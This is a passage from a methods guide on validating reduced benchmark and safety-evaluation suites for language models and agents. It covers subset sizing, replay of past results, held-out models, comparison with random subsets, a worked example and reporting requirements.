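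*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* argues that, because the conversations are representative, coverage is largely a matter of running enough of them and detecting the failures they contain. Rare failures require a very large number of conversations. By the rule of three, the failure rate could still be as high as 1 in 100,000 after 300,000 conversations without a failure. Cutting such a sample can also remove every example of a rare trigger. A failure with that rate would occur about 13 times in 1.3 million conversations, and a random 1 percent sample of them would miss all 13 about 88 percent of the time.

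## Checking a reduced suite before relying on it

An evaluator who has full results from earlier models can check how a reduced suite would have performed on those models before using it on a new model. This check only works if the evaluator decides beforehand what result would be good enough.

### Start with the decision

A decision rule such as "hold the release if the full-suite pass rate is below 85 percent" implies a tolerable error. If new models usually score around 90 percent, the estimate can be off by almost 5 points before the decision goes wrong. A goal such as "estimate the model's score" is too vague to check because it doesn't set a limit on error.

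What to check also depends on the decision the suite will inform. In their survey, Ling and colleagues recommend checking average error and bias when the suite estimates a score, reversals in the order of close models when it ranks them, and wrong calls when it tests whether a model meets a threshold. If the reduced suite can also return "not enough evidence", the evaluator should limit how often it may do so, because a suite that gives results only for easy cases will look accurate.

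### Choosing the size

Das, Patwari and colleagues (2026), in *MINCE*, describe a way to set the size from a few earlier models. They work at the chip maker AMD, where running a full benchmark on a laptop chip can take tens of hours. The method picks cases at random and only calculates how many to keep:

1. Run a few models on the full benchmark. The main experiment used seven, with 3 to 35 billion parameters.
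2. Draw 10,000 random subsets of a given size. For each subset, calculate every model's *drift*, the gap between its subset score and its full score, and keep the largest.
3. Find the limit that 95 percent of these largest drifts stay below.
4. Repeat with larger sizes, and stop at the first size that lowers the limit by less than 1 point.
5. Draw one random subset of that size and use it for all later models.

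In the results table, the "formula" column gives the ordinary margin of error at a 50 percent pass rate, with the finite-population correction, for comparison. The last two columns are for the one subset that Das and colleagues kept.

| Benchmark | Cases kept | Reduction | Simulated limit | Formula | Average drift | Largest drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval (following instructions) | 250 of 541 | 54% | 4.5 points | 4.5 | 1.0 | 1.8 |
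| GSM8K | 400 of 1,319 | 70% | 4.1 | 4.1 | 1.4 | 2.6 |
| MMLU | 1,500 of 14,042 | 89% | 2.3 | 2.4 | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| MMLU-Pro | 1,500 of 12,032 | 88% | – | 2.4 | 0.6 | 1.5 |

The simulation gives almost the same limits as the formula, so an evaluator with simple pass/fail cases could skip the simulation. It is more useful when a suite has partial credit or several scores per case. This agreement also helps explain why the method needs so few models. With any three of the seven models, it chose the same size for MMLU and GSM8K.

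The stopping rule is less convincing because it depends on the step between sizes. Das and colleagues increased the suite by 100 cases at a time on GSM8K and 500 at a time on MMLU. If drift shrinks with the square root of the suite's size, steps of 100 would have stopped the MMLU search at about 400 questions, with a limit of about 4.6 points instead of 2.3. A better rule is to choose the smallest size whose limit is below the tolerable error. On GSM8K, for example, a limit of 3 points requires 600 questions.

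The subsets also worked on most models outside the original seven. For four models that were larger or used lower-precision numbers, the average drift was 0.7 points on MMLU, 1.6 on GSM8K and 0.8 on MMLU-Pro. The exception was a version of Phi-4-mini compressed to 4-bit numbers. It scored 62.4 percent on all of IFEval and 54.2 percent on the subset, a drift of 8.2 points, while the uncompressed version drifted by 1.8. A drift of 8.2 points is more than three standard errors for a random subset of this size, so chance probably doesn't fully explain it. Das and colleagues attribute it to the combination of compression and a task with free-form answers, and suggest using larger subsets where this could matter.

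### A minimum for every group

Each group also needs a minimum number of cases, which depends on what the evaluator wants to say about it. If the model fails 10 percent of the time, the evaluator needs 29 cases to have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one failure. Estimating a pass rate near 90 percent to within 10 points takes about 35 cases, or fewer if the group itself is small.

Giving small groups more than their proportional share makes the overall score only slightly less accurate. When Liu and colleagues ran 5 percent of the cases, switching from proportional to equal group weights raised the average error from 1.9 to 2.2 points.

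### Replaying past results

In a replay, the evaluator takes a finished set of results, hides those outside the subset, makes the decision from the rest, and compares it with the decision the full results support. This takes no new model runs.

Huang (2026), in *How Many Tasks Are Enough for Agent Benchmark Decisions?*, replayed public results from four agent benchmarks. SWE-bench Lite and SWE-bench Verified test software repair, AppWorld tests agents that operate apps, and tau-bench tests customer service. For each pair of agents, Huang asked whether agent A beat agent B by more than 0, 5 or 10 percentage points. Huang revealed the tasks in hundreds of orders and tried using from 5 to 95 percent of them, in steps of 5 percentage points.

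At each budget, a rule answered "yes", "no" or "undecided". It could answer yes or no only if two conditions held:

- *Coverage.* Every task group had at least its proportional share of the tasks seen so far, rounded down, and at least one task. A group with 30 of a benchmark's 100 tasks needed six of the first 20.
- *Confidence.* When the rule resampled the observed results many times, at least 95 percent of the resamples fell on the same side of the threshold.

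Huang called a budget sufficient if it met all of these targets:

- *Wrong decisions.* The rule wrongly said yes in at most 5 percent of the cases where the full benchmark said no, and wrongly said no in at most 5 percent of the cases where it said yes.
- *Group coverage.* At most 5 percent of cases received an answer before the tasks covered every group.
- *Unresolved comparisons.* At most 25 percent of cases remained undecided.

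Huang and Shen (2026), in *ParEvalLayer*, later added OSWorld-Verified, a test of agents that control a desktop computer. These were the smallest sufficient budgets:

| Benchmark | Tasks | A better at all | Better by over 5 points | Better by over 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AppWorld | 585 | 15% | 15% | 15% |
| OSWorld-Verified | about 359 | 20% | 20% | 30% |
| tau-bench | 278 | 25% | 30% | 35% |
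| SWE-bench Verified | about 496 | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| SWE-bench Lite | about 300 | none up to 95% | 55% | 35% |

A higher threshold made the decision easier on SWE-bench Lite and harder on tau-bench. The difficulty depends on how many pairs of agents have a gap close to the threshold. If two agents are 9 points apart, it is easy to show that one is better, but hard to show whether it is better by more than 10 points.

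The SWE-bench budgets were high because the rule left too many comparisons undecided, not because it gave wrong answers. With a quarter of the tasks, it met the other targets on both versions but left 56 percent of comparisons undecided on Lite and 94 percent on Verified. With 95 percent of the tasks, it still left 27 percent undecided on Lite.

The coverage condition, which used software repositories as the groups on SWE-bench, probably explains much of the difference between AppWorld and SWE-bench Verified. When Huang required one fewer task from each repository, 75 percent of the tasks became enough on SWE-bench Lite at the zero-point threshold. The size of the gaps doesn't explain the difference, since about 70 percent of the pairs on both AppWorld and SWE-bench Verified were more than 10 points apart.

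The confidence condition is also too strict near the end of a run, because its resampling doesn't account for how few tasks remain. Suppose two agents disagree on 20 percent of tasks, and one is ahead by 11 tasks after 285 of 300. The pair would still count as undecided, although the other agent would need a net gain of 11 on the last 15 tasks to draw level. The 90 percent for SWE-bench Verified and the failure of SWE-bench Lite therefore depend on this rule, and a less strict rule might need fewer tasks. Huang tried a rule that accounts for the remaining tasks, but it used a very conservative bound and needed even more tasks.

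Running the cheapest tasks first failed badly on tau-bench. The cheapest quarter of the tasks used only 11.5 percent of the cost of a full run, but it never met the coverage condition. When a verdict was required anyway, the rule missed four of the five cases in which one agent was more than 5 points better, including both cases in which the gap was more than 10 points. The test included only four agents, so it shows that the problem can happen but not how often.

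Measuring the budget in time instead of tasks didn't help either. On 89 tasks from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work, Huang and Shen found that about 36 percent of comparisons were still undecided after 95 percent of the running time.

A replay shows whether part of a finished benchmark would have led to the same decision as the whole, not how the agents would do on future tasks. The error rates apply only to a single decision at a budget fixed in advance, so an evaluator who checks a live run repeatedly needs a sequential test.

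### Holding out the newest and strongest models

A replay is too optimistic if it uses the same models that helped choose the subset. The evaluator should set some models aside before choosing cases, fitting a prediction formula or tuning any settings.

The newest models are a natural choice to hold out. Smola split models by release date at four points between July 2024 and January 2026, used the older ones to choose benchmarks, and tested the selection on the newer ones. Repeating the split at several dates shows whether one good result was luck. The evaluator should also hold out the strongest models, since a new model isn't always a strong one and prediction formulas can fail on models stronger than those used to fit them.

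A reduced suite can rank new agents accurately and still predict their scores poorly. In *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, Ndzomga (2026) tested reduced versions of eight agent benchmarks. When the held-out agents used a scaffold that none of the earlier agents had used, the best methods for selecting tasks still had an average rank correlation of 0.92. But they predicted only 65% of the variation in scores, down from 90% when one agent at a time was held out.

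If only five or six models have full results, holding out the latest one or two can reveal a large error, but it can't show that errors are usually small. A random sample is safer in that case.

### Comparing with random subsets

A carefully chosen subset should do better than random subsets of the same size. Ling and colleagues, in their work on BestRand, made this comparison on 70 benchmarks. With 10 percent of the cases, the average errors in points were:

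| Method | 44 text benchmarks | 16 with images or other media | 10 agent benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 3.2 | 2.9 | 5.5 |
| BestRand | 2.7 | 2.6 | 4.8 |
| tinyBenchmarks | 3.3 | 2.9 | 6.0 |
| Anchor Points | 6.8 | 6.7 | 7.8 |

Only BestRand, their own method, clearly beat random selection here, and it does so by choosing among random subsets.

Comparing the chosen subset with one random subset isn't enough. In Ndzomga's tests, random sets of about 20 tasks from a 50-task version of SWE-bench had rank correlations of 0.70 to 0.98 with the full ranking. The evaluator can draw 100 or more random subsets and count how many correlate more closely with the full ranking than the chosen subset does.

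The reduced suites being compared also have to be the same size. Das and colleagues report 12 times less drift on MMLU than tinyBenchmarks, but they used 1,500 questions and tinyBenchmarks used 100. For random samples, using 15 times as many questions would by itself reduce the error almost fourfold.

### When to run the full suite

The full suite is needed when the reduced suite can't settle the decision, for example because its interval includes the release threshold. It is also needed when the new model falls outside the conditions of the check, such as when it scores higher than every earlier model, uses a new scaffold, or has been compressed like Phi-4-mini. A final safety assessment usually needs the full suite too, since it may depend on failures that only a few scenarios trigger.

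Occasional full runs also show whether the subset still works. Ndzomga suggests choosing new tasks when the rank correlation on these runs falls below 0.75. That threshold is lenient, because at a correlation of 0.75 about one pair in five is typically in the wrong order. A trigger based on the stated margin would be stricter. If the margin is right, the full score should fall outside it about once in 20 runs, and two misses in five runs would happen only about 2 percent of the time.

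### Refreshing the subset

Subsets chosen for their difficulty become outdated as models improve. Ndzomga keeps the tasks that 30 to 70 percent of earlier agents passed. Stronger agents will eventually pass nearly all of these, and the tasks that all earlier agents failed will become the informative ones. This filter is also a poor choice for finding rare failures, because it drops any task that only a few agents fail.

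Subsets can also leak into training data. *NitiBench+* (2026), a test of Thai legal knowledge, prepares for this with a private test set of 500 questions, a similar public set of 498, and a reserve of 672 to replace the private set if it leaks. A model that does much better on the public set than on the private one has probably seen the public questions. An evaluator who replaces a subset can run at least one model on both the old and new versions to help tell whether a change in scores comes from the test or from the models.

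### A worked example

Suppose a developer has 1,200 unrelated safety scenarios, 100 in each of 12 categories, and wants to run only 240 of them on each new version of a model. The developer draws 20 at random from each category, and one version passes 90 percent of the 240.

The margin for the full-suite score is about 3.4 points. For a single category with a 90 percent pass rate, it is about 12 points. A behaviour that only three of the 1,200 scenarios trigger has a 49 percent chance of keeping at least one of them. The suite therefore supports some decisions and not others:

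| Question | Can 240 scenarios answer it? |
|---|---|
| Is the full-suite pass rate above 85 percent? | Yes. The interval is 86.6 to 93.4 percent. |
| Is it above 88 percent? | No. The interval includes 88. |
| Is this version 6 points worse than the last one? | Usually. A paired test has 80 percent power for a difference of about 5.4 points. |
| Is it 2 points worse? | No. The test would detect this less than a fifth of the time. |
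| Which category is weakest? | No. If all 12 had a true pass rate of 90 percent, there would be a 75 percent chance of at least one scoring 80 or lower. |
| Is a severe failure absent from the full suite? | No. Even if none of the 240 shows it, up to 13 of the 1,200 could plausibly trigger it. |

The first answer depends on the score being well above the threshold. If a version scored 86 percent on the full suite, the reduced suite's result would be inconclusive about nine times in ten, and the full suite would then be needed.

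A larger subset would let the developer answer more of these questions. A margin of 10 points in every category requires 312 scenarios in total, or 26 per category, and a margin of 5 points requires 708. A 95 percent chance of including the three-scenario behaviour requires about 760. If tests of earlier models have shown which scenarios trigger it, the developer can add those three and report them separately.

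A sensible plan is to run the 240 scenarios on each version during development and all 1,200 before release. For 20 development versions and one release, this takes 6,000 runs instead of 25,200.

### What to report

Readers can't judge a reduced suite from its size and score alone. A report should state:

- the decision the suite is for, the tolerable error, and whether the target is the full-suite score or behaviour in similar situations
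- the number of cases in the full and reduced suites, in total and per group, with a list of the cases kept or a way to reproduce the draw
- how the evaluator chose the cases and calculated the score, including any weights or predictions
- which source models the evaluator used, how recent they are, and whether the new model is stronger than all of them
- the average and largest errors on held-out models, next to the same figures for random subsets of equal size
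- for comparisons, the required difference, the rule for deciding, and the shares of wrong and undecided results
- the margin of error overall and for each group, taking related cases and repeated runs into account
- any kinds of failure that appear in the full suite's past results but have no scenario in the reduced suite
- any differences in prompts, judges or scaffolds between the full and reduced runs
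- the date of the last full run and what would trigger the next one

For the worked example, the main statement could be: "The model passed 90 percent of 240 scenarios, 20 drawn at random from each of 12 categories. We estimate that it would pass 87 to 93 percent of the full 1,200. We cannot draw conclusions from this result about individual categories or rare failures."
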